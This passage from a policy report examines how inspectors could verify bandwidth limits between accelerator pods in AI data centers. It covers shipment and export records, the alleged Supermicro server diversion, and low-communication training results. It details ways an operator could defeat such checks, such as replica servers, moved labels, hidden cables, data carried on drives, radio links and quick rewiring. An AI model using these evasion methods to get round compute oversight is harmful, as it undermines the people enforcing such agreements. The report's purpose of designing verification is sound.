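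Sales records for switch chips could help fill this gap. Many brands sell switches, but Broadcom and Nvidia design most of the fastest chips inside them, with Cisco and Marvell among the other suppliers. If these companies reported how many chips they sold to each switch maker, inspectors could check whether each switch maker had reported all its switches. Chinese companies such as Huawei also make their own switch chips, so the records would be incomplete without theirs.

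Transceivers are much harder to trace through shipment records. Dozens of companies make them, including the Chinese firms InnoLight and Eoptolink and the American firm Coherent. Network brands put their own labels and part numbers on modules that other companies made, so the same module may appear in two companies' records under different names. Independent sellers offer compatible modules, and brokers trade used ones. Sellers can rewrite a module's identity data, so a serial number is less reliable for tracing a transceiver's history than an accelerator's.

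The market for optical modules is also more concentrated further up the supply chain. Most 400 Gb/s modules contain a signal-processing chip, and Broadcom and Marvell supply most of these chips. Their chip sales would give inspectors a rough ceiling on the world's supply of fast modules, though some newer designs leave the chip out. That ceiling would be of little help in checking a count of 48 modules in one hall.

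Plain fiber is practically untraceable because telephone and internet companies buy enormous amounts of it, installers cut it to length, and one strand looks much like another. Manufacturers may put a serial number on a cable with factory-fitted connectors, but an operator could assemble a cable on site instead.

| Item | Number in the example hall | Makers | Identity | Use of shipment records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
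| Accelerators | 2,048 | Few | Serial number, and a cryptographic key in recent models | Strong |
| Switches | 16 | Several brands | Serial number on the case and in software | Strong for new ones, weaker for used ones |
| Switch chips | Usually one per switch | Few | Maker's production records | Useful check on switch makers |
| Transceivers | 4,096 | Dozens | Serial number, in memory that sellers can rewrite | Weak |
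| Plain fiber | Thousands of strands | Many | Usually none | Almost none |

Inspectors can't use national customs totals to learn how many fast optical transceivers entered a country. Countries classify traded goods with a shared system of six-digit codes, and importers usually put transceivers under 8517.62, which covers machines that receive, convert and transmit data. They use the same code for data-center switches and home Wi-Fi routers.

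Records of individual shipments are more helpful because they name the buyer and the seller. The Straits Times describes records from ImportGenius, a trade-data company, that showed Nvidia hardware going to the Indonesian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed in late November 2026 over the risk that advanced chips would reach unauthorized users. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

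According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed earlier that month. He said Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of its GPUs. The US government evidently did not consider Nvidia's count sufficient.

### What US export controls already record

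US export control is the closest existing system to the one inspectors would need. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of advanced chips, and its officers visit foreign buyers to check that the goods are where they should be (post-shipment verification). These visits can fail if the buyer stages the equipment, as US prosecutors allege in a case involving servers made by Supermicro.

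In November 2026 the department extended its controls from shipping chips to renting them out, with a rule that BIS (2026) describes as covering remote access to advanced "chips and servers". The rule took effect on November 19 and is open for public comment until January 19, 2027, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a license if they know that covered chips will go to a data center that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need one for most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

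The rule defines a large amount as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. If the example hall used H100s, renting a little over a third of them to such companies would cross the threshold.

The rule also adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites joined by a network so that they can share work, so whether it applies to an operator can depend on how the operator's halls are connected. However, it covers only advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and the related software and technology, not ordinary switches and transceivers. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, including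 who owns them. These records would help inspectors find out who uses a hall, but they could not replace a list of its cables.

The Chip Security Act, which is not yet law, would go further towards an inventory. It is set to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have some means of location tracking or inventory monitoring. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (2026), reports that the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed agreed on December 3 to include it in the annual defense bill. Congress had not yet released the final text.

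A more detailed version from June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would count regular on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's approved location as a way to meet the requirement. A company with US headquarters could instead regularly confirm that all its covered chips were accounted for, if it kept control of their repair and disposal. The Commerce Department could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user. Together, these provisions come close to providing the records an inspector would want for accelerators, including records of removals, which are hard to confirm for transceivers.

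The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would not give inspectors similar records for network equipment, because it covers only products with the export classification numbers for advanced chips and the computers that contain them. It also excludes products located in the United States, so an agreement between the United States and China could not rely on it for records of American data halls.

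On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware had reported that Nvidia required the software only of cloud companies in Southeast Asia seeking official partner status. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for BIS audits. The software covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs so far, a small share of the millions that Nvidia has sold.

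TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an Italian report, describes the software as a program that runs on the customer's servers, collects operating data and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. It supports three generations of accelerator but can cryptographically confirm that components are genuine only for the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not for Hopper, which includes the H100. Nvidia has not given a date for the requirement or explained exactly how it will verify locations. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* adds that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse.

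Nvidia also says it will continue its physical checks at customers' sites after delivery. The announcement gives the software's coverage in GPUs and does not mention switches or optics.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Equipment covered | Switches and transceivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department rule on remote access | In force since November 19 | Advanced AI chips and computers that contain them | Not covered, unless they contain such a chip |
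| Chip Security Act | Expected in the defense bill, not yet law | Advanced AI chips and computers that contain them, outside the US | Not in the 2025 definition |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Announced as mandatory for non-US neoclouds, with no start date | Data-center GPUs | Not mentioned |
| Nvidia's checks after delivery | Continuing | Nvidia products at customers' sites | Not mentioned |

An agreement with an interconnect limit would therefore have to require new network records. Switches are the obvious place to start, since there are few of them and one missing switch matters. Makers could report the serial number, capacity and buyer of every switch above a certain speed, and buyers could report resales. Nvidia sells switches and transceivers as well as accelerators, so it could extend its existing checks to them fairly easily.

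Vendors' records are most convincing when the equipment crosses a border. When an American operator buys transceivers from InnoLight, a Chinese company, China could check the American declaration against its own companies' sales. If a Chinese hall bought all its equipment from Chinese companies, the same government could influence both the operator's declaration and the vendors' reports, so an American inspector would have little reason to trust a match between them. A Chinese inspector would have the same problem with an American hall full of American equipment.

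## How could a site mislead inspectors, and what guards against it?

An operator can prepare most of what inspectors see in a hall before they arrive. A dishonest operator could pass off one piece of equipment as another, move equipment between counts, join pods by a path that inspectors overlook, or rewire the hall after they leave. In a US criminal case about AI servers, prosecutors allege that inspectors were shown the same fake equipment twice.

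### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, a Californian company that builds AI servers, with conspiring to send servers with Nvidia chips to China without the required licenses. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Supermicro is not a defendant. The account below consists of allegations from the indictment.

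According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. A shipping company then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

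Prosecutors allege that the defendants staged thousands of non-working replica servers where the buyer was supposedly storing the real ones, including for a Supermicro compliance audit in August 2025. The auditors recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. At the usual eight accelerators per server, that would be almost 17,000, enough for eight halls like the example.

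Some of the same replicas allegedly appeared again at a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly moved serial-number labels onto the replicas and their boxes while surveillance cameras recorded them. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, adds that Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-center space for its purchases.

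Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and he is due to be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, so the charges against both men remain unproven. Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, reported that Liaw's trial had been moved to March 2027, but EconoTimes wrote on December 1 that he was due in court on May 3.

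Supermicro says it is a victim of the alleged scheme. According to Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*, the company said in August that a review led by independent board members had found no evidence that its current senior managers knew about the scheme. Fortune (2026) reports that Supermicro also dismissed some sales, technical support and business development staff for breaking company rules.

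### Testing what a label claims

If the allegations are true, the auditors counted servers that looked right and had the right labels, but almost none of them were real. Comparing the labels with shipment records might not have exposed this, because the labels could carry the serial numbers of real servers that Supermicro had shipped.

Labels can also hide real equipment. In a separate case in Houston, prosecutors allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings on goods with an invented brand name.

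The simplest better test is to switch a server on, because a replica draws no power and computes nothing. Inspectors could disconnect the server from the network, so that no machine elsewhere could do the work for it, then give it a calculation with inputs they have just generated and time the answer.

Inspectors can also verify a chip's identity using a secret key that manufacturers put in recent accelerators. They send the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and they check the signature against the manufacturer's records. The number is new each time, so a recorded answer is useless. Older chips may not support the test (Nvidia's own fleet software cannot confirm H100s in this way). Inspectors also have to trust the manufacturer, so a Chinese inspector in an American data center might prefer to time a calculation instead.

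Inspectors don't need to test many servers to find replicas. If every server in a warehouse is a replica, the first test reveals it. If one in ten is, testing 29 chosen at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

Testing how network equipment performs is usually more reliable than reading its stored identity, because sellers can rewrite a transceiver's memory. Inspectors can plug a module into their own switch and measure its speed. They can test a throttling device by sending it data faster than the cap and measuring how fast the data comes out.

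These tests would catch a device that does less than its label claims, but they are less likely to catch one that has extra functions. A switch could work exactly as declared and also contain a radio, and a throttling device could work correctly during the test and then change its behavior when it receives a hidden signal. The best defense is for inspectors to take away a few randomly chosen units and dismantle them. Cankaya proposes that operators do the same with the monitoring devices that inspectors bring.

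No instrument can guard against a biased inspector, such as the alleged "friendly" auditor. To reduce that risk, an agreement could let the inspecting body choose its own teams, rotate them between sites and pay for their travel and lodging. IAEA safeguards let a state object to individual inspectors. If an AI agreement did the same, it might limit how many a state can reject.

### Equipment moved between counts

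Freezing a hall during the count prevents an operator from showing inspectors the same switch in two rooms. The operator could still show the same switch at two sites in different weeks, or the same replicas to two sets of inspectors, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case.

Inspectors can guard against changed serial-number labels by attaching their own tags. Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, developed one for counting missiles. It is a patch of clear resin containing tiny reflective flakes, which settle in a random pattern that nobody can reproduce. Inspectors photograph the patch under lights from several angles and compare the photographs on the next visit. If a tagged server later has a different serial number, they know that someone changed the label.

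Tagging the example hall's 256 servers and 16 switches would take about 23 hours at five minutes each. Transceivers are too small and numerous to tag this way. A tag identifies only the surface it is stuck to, so inspectors would have to put it on a part of the frame that technicians never replace, and would still have to test the hardware inside.

The other defense is to visit several of an operator's sites on the same day, because a truck can move racks between cities overnight. This requires more inspectors, and it helps only with sites they know about. Equipment that has gone to a secret site would show up as a shortage against the shipment records, provided that inspectors had authenticated the equipment that remained.

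### Paths that are not cables

Inspectors look for undeclared fibers by tracing cables, searching the building and measuring the fibers that leave it, but pods can also exchange data without any cable.

A site could get around a bandwidth cap by carrying data out of its pods on drives. A full set of gradients for Llama 3.1 405B is 810 GB, which fits on a single solid-state drive, and servers are built so that technicians can change drives quickly. Carrying one set out of each pod every day would average about 9 MB/s, or 75 times the lower proposed cap of 1 Mb/s. This would only help an operator whose training method could tolerate a day between exchanges. Inspectors can seal the drive bays and record the drives' serial numbers.

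A site could also send data by radio, but unintended radio emissions from computers are too slow to be a serious concern. Cankaya surveyed experiments that used such emissions to get data out of computers with no network connection. Under laboratory conditions, the fastest reached about 1,000 bits per second at three meters, about a thousandth of the 1 Mb/s cap, and about 100 bits per second at seven meters.

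A deliberate transmitter is far faster. The 500 Mb/s radio link that worries Scher and Thiergart would take 3.6 hours to send one full set of Llama gradients, which is too slow to be useful for ordinary training. But their example of a low-communication run needs only about 100 Mb/s, and the link could carry almost five times that.

The suggested defense against radio links is a metal screen. A good shielded enclosure weakens radio signals by a factor of a million or more, but signals leak through gaps around doors, air vents and openings for pipes. Inspectors can test the screen by putting a transmitter inside and a receiver outside. A screen around the building would not stop two pods inside it from communicating, so each of the example hall's 16 pods would need its own, which would stop working whenever a technician opened a door to replace a part.

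Cankaya suggests jamming radio links by filling the hall with radio noise. This would cost little but only works if nothing in the building legitimately uses radio, so technicians would have to give up phones, Wi-Fi and wireless headsets. Lasers aimed through the air could carry much more data than radio, but they need a clear line of sight, so solid panels between the pods would block them.

### How fast could a hall be rewired?

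Since technicians can undo an interconnect limit after a visit, inspectors need to know how long that would take.

The fastest well-known installation of a large cluster is Colossus, which xAI built in Memphis in 2024. Nvidia said that the two companies built the facility, with its 100,000 accelerators, in 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. A crew working at that average rate, about 820 accelerators a day, would equip the example hall in two and a half days, including power and cooling. xAI had far more workers on site than a hall of this size would have, but a government that wanted to break an agreement could also send a large crew.

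Recabling a hall that already works is a smaller job. The table below assumes ten technicians and five minutes per cable, the same time assumed for tracing one.

| Change to the isolated pods | Cables to move or add | Extra switches | Time for ten technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three links from each pod to a hidden switch | 48 | 1 | 24 minutes |
| Rail-only wiring, two groups of 1,024 accelerators | 1,792 | 0 | 15 hours |
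| One full training cluster | 3,072 | 32 | 26 hours |

In the last row, each pod's switch keeps half its accelerators. Technicians move the other 1,024 cables to new switches and add 2,048 between switches. These times exclude laying long cables through the trays and setting up and testing the new network, which could add days, but an operator could have laid the cables in advance and called them spares.

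These rewiring times are short compared with a training run. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million accelerator-hours, which is 57 days on 2,048 accelerators. If inspectors came every 30 days on dates the operator knew, ten technicians working with rail-only wiring would spend 15 hours restoring the pods before each visit and 15 hours undoing that work afterwards. The operator would lose about 4 percent of the month, plus the days of the visit. It could save the half-trained model and resume training later. Scheduled visits alone would therefore do little to stop a training run.

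Surprise visits are much more effective against large changes. The ten technicians could restore the pods with 24 hours' notice, but the operator would need about 75 technicians with only two hours' notice. Two hours is still enough to put back the 48 diverted links.

An agreement can also make rewiring slower. It could ban spare switches, patch panels and unlit fibers between pods, and require cables just long enough to reach the pod's own switch. An operator would then have to bring new equipment into the building to join the pods.

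The IAEA has a similar timing problem with plutonium. It estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, and it aims to detect a diversion within a month. Rewiring is faster than that, but the operator then has to train the model for weeks. An inspection during training would still be in time to matter, unless the operator could hide the wiring first.

### Seals and cameras

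Seals show whether someone has opened a cabinet since the last visit. The IAEA's traditional seal is a small metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire. The agency photographs random scratches inside the cap before use, and an inspector later removes the cap and sends it back for comparison with the photographs. Newer electronic seals pass light through a loop of fiber and record the time whenever someone opens or closes the loop.

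Electronic seals suit data centers better because technicians have to open cabinets often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 accelerators, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed about three-quarters of them to hardware. At that rate, the example hall would have roughly three hardware failures every four days. A restart fixes some failures, but others need a technician. Inspectors could compare the seal's record of openings with the operator's repair log and retrace the cables in the opened racks.

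A seal records that someone opened a cabinet but doesn't stop them, and inspectors learn about it only on their next visit unless the seal can send an alarm. It also protects only the door it is on, so a cabinet with a removable back panel or an open cable slot needs more than one. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested hundreds of types of seal and found that a practiced person could open and reclose most of them quickly with ordinary tools, without leaving signs that an inspector would normally notice. Inspectors should use seals that are hard to copy, vary the types, and back them up with cameras.

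Cameras can show what happened while a cabinet was open. The IAEA puts its cameras in tamper-evident housings with backup batteries and digitally signs each picture so nobody can substitute an old one. It takes pictures at intervals shorter than the time someone would need to remove the guarded item.

A technician can move a cable in about a minute, so under this rule a camera would have to take a picture at least every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. Thirty cameras would produce about 2.6 million pictures a month. Software would have to pick out the ones that show movement near a rack, and people would check those.

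Cameras miss whatever is behind a closed door or under a raised floor. A person can also block the view of a cable, although inspectors would see that someone was there. Operators will object to cameras that show screens or customers' equipment, so they and the inspectors would have to agree on what each camera points at.

In the Supermicro case, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded the brokers preparing replicas for the Commerce Department's visit, and prosecutors cite the footage as evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice does not say who ran the cameras. A camera helps inspectors only if they receive its footage and the operator can't switch it off unnoticed.

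### Guarded entrances

Guards at the entrances could stop equipment from entering or leaving a hall between visits. The closest precedent began in 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union started monitoring each other's missile plants under the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. American monitors lived next to a plant in Votkinsk, Russia, and Soviet monitors lived next to one in Magna, Utah. START I continued the practice, and Americans stayed at Votkinsk until 2009.

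The Soviet Union was allowed to make the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20, so the monitors could not rely on how a missile looked. The United States therefore installed a large X-ray machine at Votkinsk to look inside the canisters as they left by rail.

Monitors at a data center would have a harder job, because they are looking for smaller items and deliveries of replacement parts are routine. They could easily notice the 32 extra switches of a full training cluster, or racks of accelerators leaving for another site. They would probably find a single switch too, if they opened or X-rayed every large box. But a person can carry transceivers in a pocket and a coil of thin fiber in a bag, so guards would have to search everyone who enters, as in some prisons. Rail-only wiring needs no new switches, and the operator could make many of its cables on site from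 plain fiber.

Guarded entrances work best against changes that need bulky equipment, and short-notice visits work best against changes that take many hours to undo. The 48 extra links need little equipment or time, so inspectors would have to rely on seals and cameras to detect them.

### Why network taps need inspected wiring

A network tap copies the traffic on a link so that someone can check it later. On fiber, an optical splitter can divert part of the light to the tap and let the rest continue. In Cankaya's design, the tap records only the time and a cryptographic fingerprint of the data, and the operator keeps the data itself. If inspectors later pick a fingerprint, the operator has to produce matching data and show, inside a secure computing facility, that the data came from permitted work.

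The German stock exchange, for example, already uses dozens of similar devices to record its members' trading traffic with precise times. Cankaya estimates that tapping all traffic between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the site's price. Tapping the fiber links inside it would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 percent, and inspectors could check only a random sample of the accelerators' traffic because there is so much of it.

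An inspector who traces the cable from a pod's declared exit learns where it goes but not what data it carries. A tap on that cable could show whether the data matches users' requests and the model's answers.

A tap, like a throttling device, covers only the cable it is on, so an undeclared fiber between two pods would bypass it. Cankaya's first requirement is therefore that all traffic into and out of a server pass through at least one tap. The claim that taps at the edge of a site can cover everything assumes that the site has no other connection. The cost estimates leave out the physical security needed to prevent a bypass. Someone has to inspect the wiring before the taps' records are of much use, and seals or cameras have to guard against later changes.

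Several taps along the same route can expose an unexpected path between two tapped links, because data that passes one tap and never reaches the next must have gone somewhere else. They would not expose a fiber that avoids every tap.

Copper cables leave another gap because a splitter cannot divert part of an electrical signal as it does with light. A tap on a fast copper cable has to read the signal and send it on again, and Cankaya expects such taps to be costly and to need at least a year of development before production. If the rule is that pods may not communicate, this gap matters little as long as the copper stays inside one pod. But an operator could run a copper cable between pods in neighboring racks, which are close enough for copper to reach, and inspectors would have to find that cable by visual inspection.

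Someone could also tamper with or replace the taps, so they need the same safeguards as the cables they monitor. Cankaya proposes protecting the taps with tamper-evident enclosures and cameras.

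## What would a passed inspection show about training?

Suppose inspectors find the example hall's 16 pods wired exactly as declared, with a working throttling device on each pod's only exit. The operator can't train a large model across the pods in the ordinary way, because no path between them is fast enough. But newer training methods need much less traffic between pods, and training inside a single pod needs none.

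### A test on real accelerators

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested an interconnect limit on two Microsoft Azure cloud servers. Each server had two Nvidia A100 accelerators and stood in for a pod. A 100 Gb/s Ethernet link joined the servers, and a small program on each counted the data going in and out.

The training runs continued training two existing language models, one with 8 billion weights and a smaller mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The serving runs used a text model, an image generator and a video generator.

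| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Low-communication training | Mostly none, with bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Text serving | About 10 KB/s |

Ordinary training sent at least 200,000 times as much data as serving text. Images produced the most serving traffic, even at only one request every two seconds. Videos produced less because they took so long to compute. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concluded that an alert at 1 MB/s, together with a limit of 2 GB in any hour, would separate training from serving on their equipment. Loading a model was the only legitimate use that exceeded the limit.

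They then tried to get past their own alert with DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), a method from Google DeepMind. It works in rounds:

1. Every pod starts with the same weights and trains on its own text for many steps without contacting the others.
2. Each pod calculates how far its weights have moved since the start of the round.
3. The pods average these changes, apply the average to the weights they started with, and begin the next round from the result.

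Each round in this test had 500 steps, so the pods exchanged data once for every 500 exchanges in ordinary training. Total traffic between the servers fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The run still triggered the alert because each exchange produced a burst hundreds of times larger than any in text serving.

Sending the data more evenly would not have kept an operator below the alert level in this test. At 2 GB/s, the ordinary run's 10 TB takes about 83 minutes. Spreading 100 GB over the same time gives 20 MB/s, which is still 20 times the alert level. The operator would also have to make the exchanges smaller or less frequent, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test methods that do this.

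The paper acknowledges that its test was far from a real data center. Four older accelerators ran small models, while a production system may spread one model over dozens of chips. The counting program ran on the operator's own machines, so an ordinary software developer could falsify its reports. It took readings only every 15 seconds and monitored only the main Ethernet link and the connections inside each server. It would have missed traffic on a second cable or the management network, but cable inspection can find such links.

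### How thin a link is enough?

DiLoCo reduces how often pods exchange data. Operators can also compress each exchange, for example by sending only the largest changes and rounding them to a few bits. Scher and Thiergart combine both methods in their low-communication case, in which each pod sends 8.1 GB every 620 seconds instead of 810 GB every 6.2 seconds. This gives their figure of about 13 MB/s.

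A 1 Gb/s cable carries 125 MB/s, almost ten times what each pod needs for the low-communication run. For ordinary training, an operator has to divert at least 48 fast ports in the example hall and hide a fast switch. For the low-communication run, the operator needs only one cheap copper cable from each pod to a small office switch. These 16 cables would look like the hall's management cables, of which there are at least 256. Inspectors who skipped the management ports because they are too slow for ordinary training would miss all 16. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one, inspectors would have to trace about 44 of the 256. Counting cables is therefore much more likely to reveal an ordinary training network than a single slow link.

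Under Lucid Computing's cap of 1 Gb/s, a hall's declared exits could carry the traffic needed to train a Llama-sized model across its pods, so inspectors could trace every cable during such a run and find no violation.

The cap of 1 Mb/s is much harder to work under. Even with its data compressed a hundredfold to 8.1 GB, a pod would need about 18 hours to send it. A pod completes more than 10,000 ordinary training steps in that time, but the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite went no higher than 500 steps between exchanges. In one, a model with 1.1 billion weights did slightly worse than normal at 125 steps and worse still at 500. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the longer the copies train apart, the further they drift from one another and the less useful their average becomes.

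Operators could also divide the model itself between pods. In pipeline parallelism, each pod holds some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results for every token to the next pod. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a pod limited to 1 Mb/s could pass on about 12.5 tokens per second, even for a model designed to keep these results small. Compressing the results a hundredfold could raise this to 1,250 tokens per second, about 2,000 times slower than Llama's actual training.

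### Low-communication training at larger scale

Scher and Thiergart multiplied bandwidth savings from separate experiments on small models, so their 13.1 MB/s is a rough guess at what a large run would need. Developers have since trained larger models this way.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, describes Covenant-72B as the largest published run of the DiLoCo type. It has 72.7 billion weights, and its developers compressed each exchange by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality. The computers were computing 94.5 percent of the time instead of waiting for data. The model matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. According to 0G Labs (2026), a competitor, 70 contributors supplied the computing power. The run used about 4.8 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, roughly an eightieth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

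0G Labs claims in a press release that it trained a larger model, with 107 billion weights, over ordinary 1 Gb/s connections in July 2025. The company said in March 2026 that it had started to retrain the model in public and would release the weights, which would let outsiders check the result.

Google's work is smaller but better documented. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, divided the accelerators into eight groups, each with a full copy of the model. They split the weights into 24 parts and exchanged one part at each step, which avoids large bursts of traffic. Models with 2, 5 and 9 billion weights matched the results of ordinary training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. ZDNet Korea's *구글, 학습·추론 모두 효율로 승부…AI 인프라 판 흔든다* (2026) reports that Google also trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over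 links of 2 to 5 Gb/s.

In Google's system, the computer that combines the updates uses only ordinary processors, so inspectors looking for accelerators would not notice it. The groups don't wait for one another, so if one drops out, the others continue and it can rejoin later. Disconnecting a few pods during an inspection would therefore slow the run but not stop it.

But Google's result does not show that training works under the proposed caps. If a Llama-sized run exchanged every part of the model once every 24 steps without compression, each pod would need to send about 5.4 GB/s, more than 40 times the 1 Gb/s cap. Adding Covenant's compression would cut this to about 37 MB/s, which fits under the 1 Gb/s cap but is about 300 times the 1 Mb/s cap. Nobody appears to have published a run of that size that combines Google's method with Covenant's compression.

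Rahman modeled how connection speed affects the cost of a training run of 10^25 operations, the level above which the EU requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models. The costs below are for the cheapest hardware that could finish the run within about two years.

| Connection speed | Hardware cost |
|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | $13 million |
| 100 Mb/s | $31 million |
| 30 Mb/s | $119 million |
| 10 Mb/s | $2.8 billion |

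The model assumes groups of at most 16 H100s or their equivalent, an eighth of a pod, so these dollar figures don't transfer directly to the example hall. Slowing the connections from 1 Gb/s to 30 Mb/s multiplies the cost by about 9, and slowing them to 10 Mb/s multiplies it by another 23. This suggests that a cap has to be at or below about 10 Mb/s to be a serious obstacle. Rahman warns that the formulas come from experiments with at most 16 groups and 16 billion weights, and that applying them to larger runs means extrapolating by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size. The example hall has 16 pods, so it is within the tested number of groups but not the tested model size.

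Scher and Thiergart think better methods are unlikely to close the gap between training and serving traffic, though they expect the caps to need regular adjustment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more pessimistic. It describes it as unclear whether low-communication training can keep up with the frontier, but warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. The results so far fit a middle position. The methods have improved quickly enough to make a 1 Gb/s cap look weak for models that fit in one pod, but no published method comes close to working at 1 Mb/s.

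### How strong is the 350-fold estimate?

Lucid Computing intends its 1 Gb/s cap only for models too large for one pod. The company assumes that current frontier models have about 6 trillion weights and considers an operator who wants to train one ten times larger. That model would need about 480 TB of memory during training, and a rack with 72 accelerators has 13.5 TB of fast memory. DiLoCo needs a full copy of the model in every group, so the operator would have to spread each copy over many racks and send intermediate results through the throttled links.

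The estimate of at least 350 works like this:

- Without a cap, one rack could train on about 12,000 tokens per second.
- If the operator also uses the racks' slower memory, each copy needs 16 racks. Every token's results cross the 15 boundaries between racks twice, once forward and once back, so there are 30 crossings.
- Each crossing carries about 8 KB after a fourfold compression, or 240 KB per token in total.
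- Because the design's router picks racks at random, and only one in 16 holds the layers that need a given piece of data, the operator has to send each piece about 16 times. This raises the total to almost 4 MB per token.
- A link of 125 MB/s can carry about 32 tokens per second at that rate, roughly 370 times fewer than 12,000.

On these numbers, 10,000 racks would need about four years for a run that 440 unrestricted racks could finish in three months.

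Like the figures behind the cap, this estimate comes from the company's AI-generated analysis of its own untested design. Some of its assumptions favor the operator, such as no time lost to failures, and others favor the cap, such as a rack speed of 720 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. Rahman's figure for the same rack, 162 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, implies about 324 quadrillion at 8 bits. At that lower speed, the rack would lose less computation while waiting for data, and the multiple would fall to about 170.

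Assigning racks to routers at random matters even more. If the operator could choose which racks sit behind each router, it could group racks that hold the same layers, and Lucid Computing says the multiple could then fall to about 25. Lucid Computing recommends that auditors assign racks to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. Inspectors would therefore have to check the wiring between routers and pods as well as between pods.

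The estimate does not cover models that fit in one pod, and the router would not help much with those. In DiLoCo, every pod needs the same averaged update, so it doesn't matter which pod receives it first.

### When honest serving needs a faster network

A low bandwidth cap leaves less room for training but may also block legitimate work. Scher and Thiergart's figure of 85 KB/s per pod assumes that only text enters and leaves. Some common ways of serving models send much more data.

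One is to process prompts and write answers on separate groups of accelerators. As a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token, called the key-value cache, and uses them to write the answer. The first group therefore has to send the cache to the second. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token in each. At two bytes per number, that is about 516 KB for a token that takes only 17 bits to send as text. A pod that read 40,000 tokens per second would send out about 21 GB/s, about a sixth of what it would send in ordinary training. ZDNet Korea reports that Google has a method that shrinks the cache at least sixfold, but a sixfold reduction would still leave more than 3 GB/s.

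An agreement could deal with this by requiring both groups to be in the same pod, which has enough internal bandwidth. Operators who now use a separate prompt-processing cluster would have to reorganize it. The July prototype gives no evidence on this because Sarbakysh and Moskvin left the key-value cache out of their tests.

One model could also be spread over several racks. If half of Llama's layers were in one pod and half in another, each token would require sending 16,384 numbers across the boundary. At 40,000 tokens per second, that is 1.3 GB/s, ten times the looser cap, so the pod has to hold the whole model. Lucid Computing estimates that a 6-trillion-weight model takes up 6 TB at one byte per weight, which fits in a rack, but that a model ten times larger would need at least five racks. *Beyond Training* (2026) predicts that mixture-of-experts designs will reduce the network traffic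 needed to serve a frontier model. If that happens, smaller pods and lower caps would become more practical.

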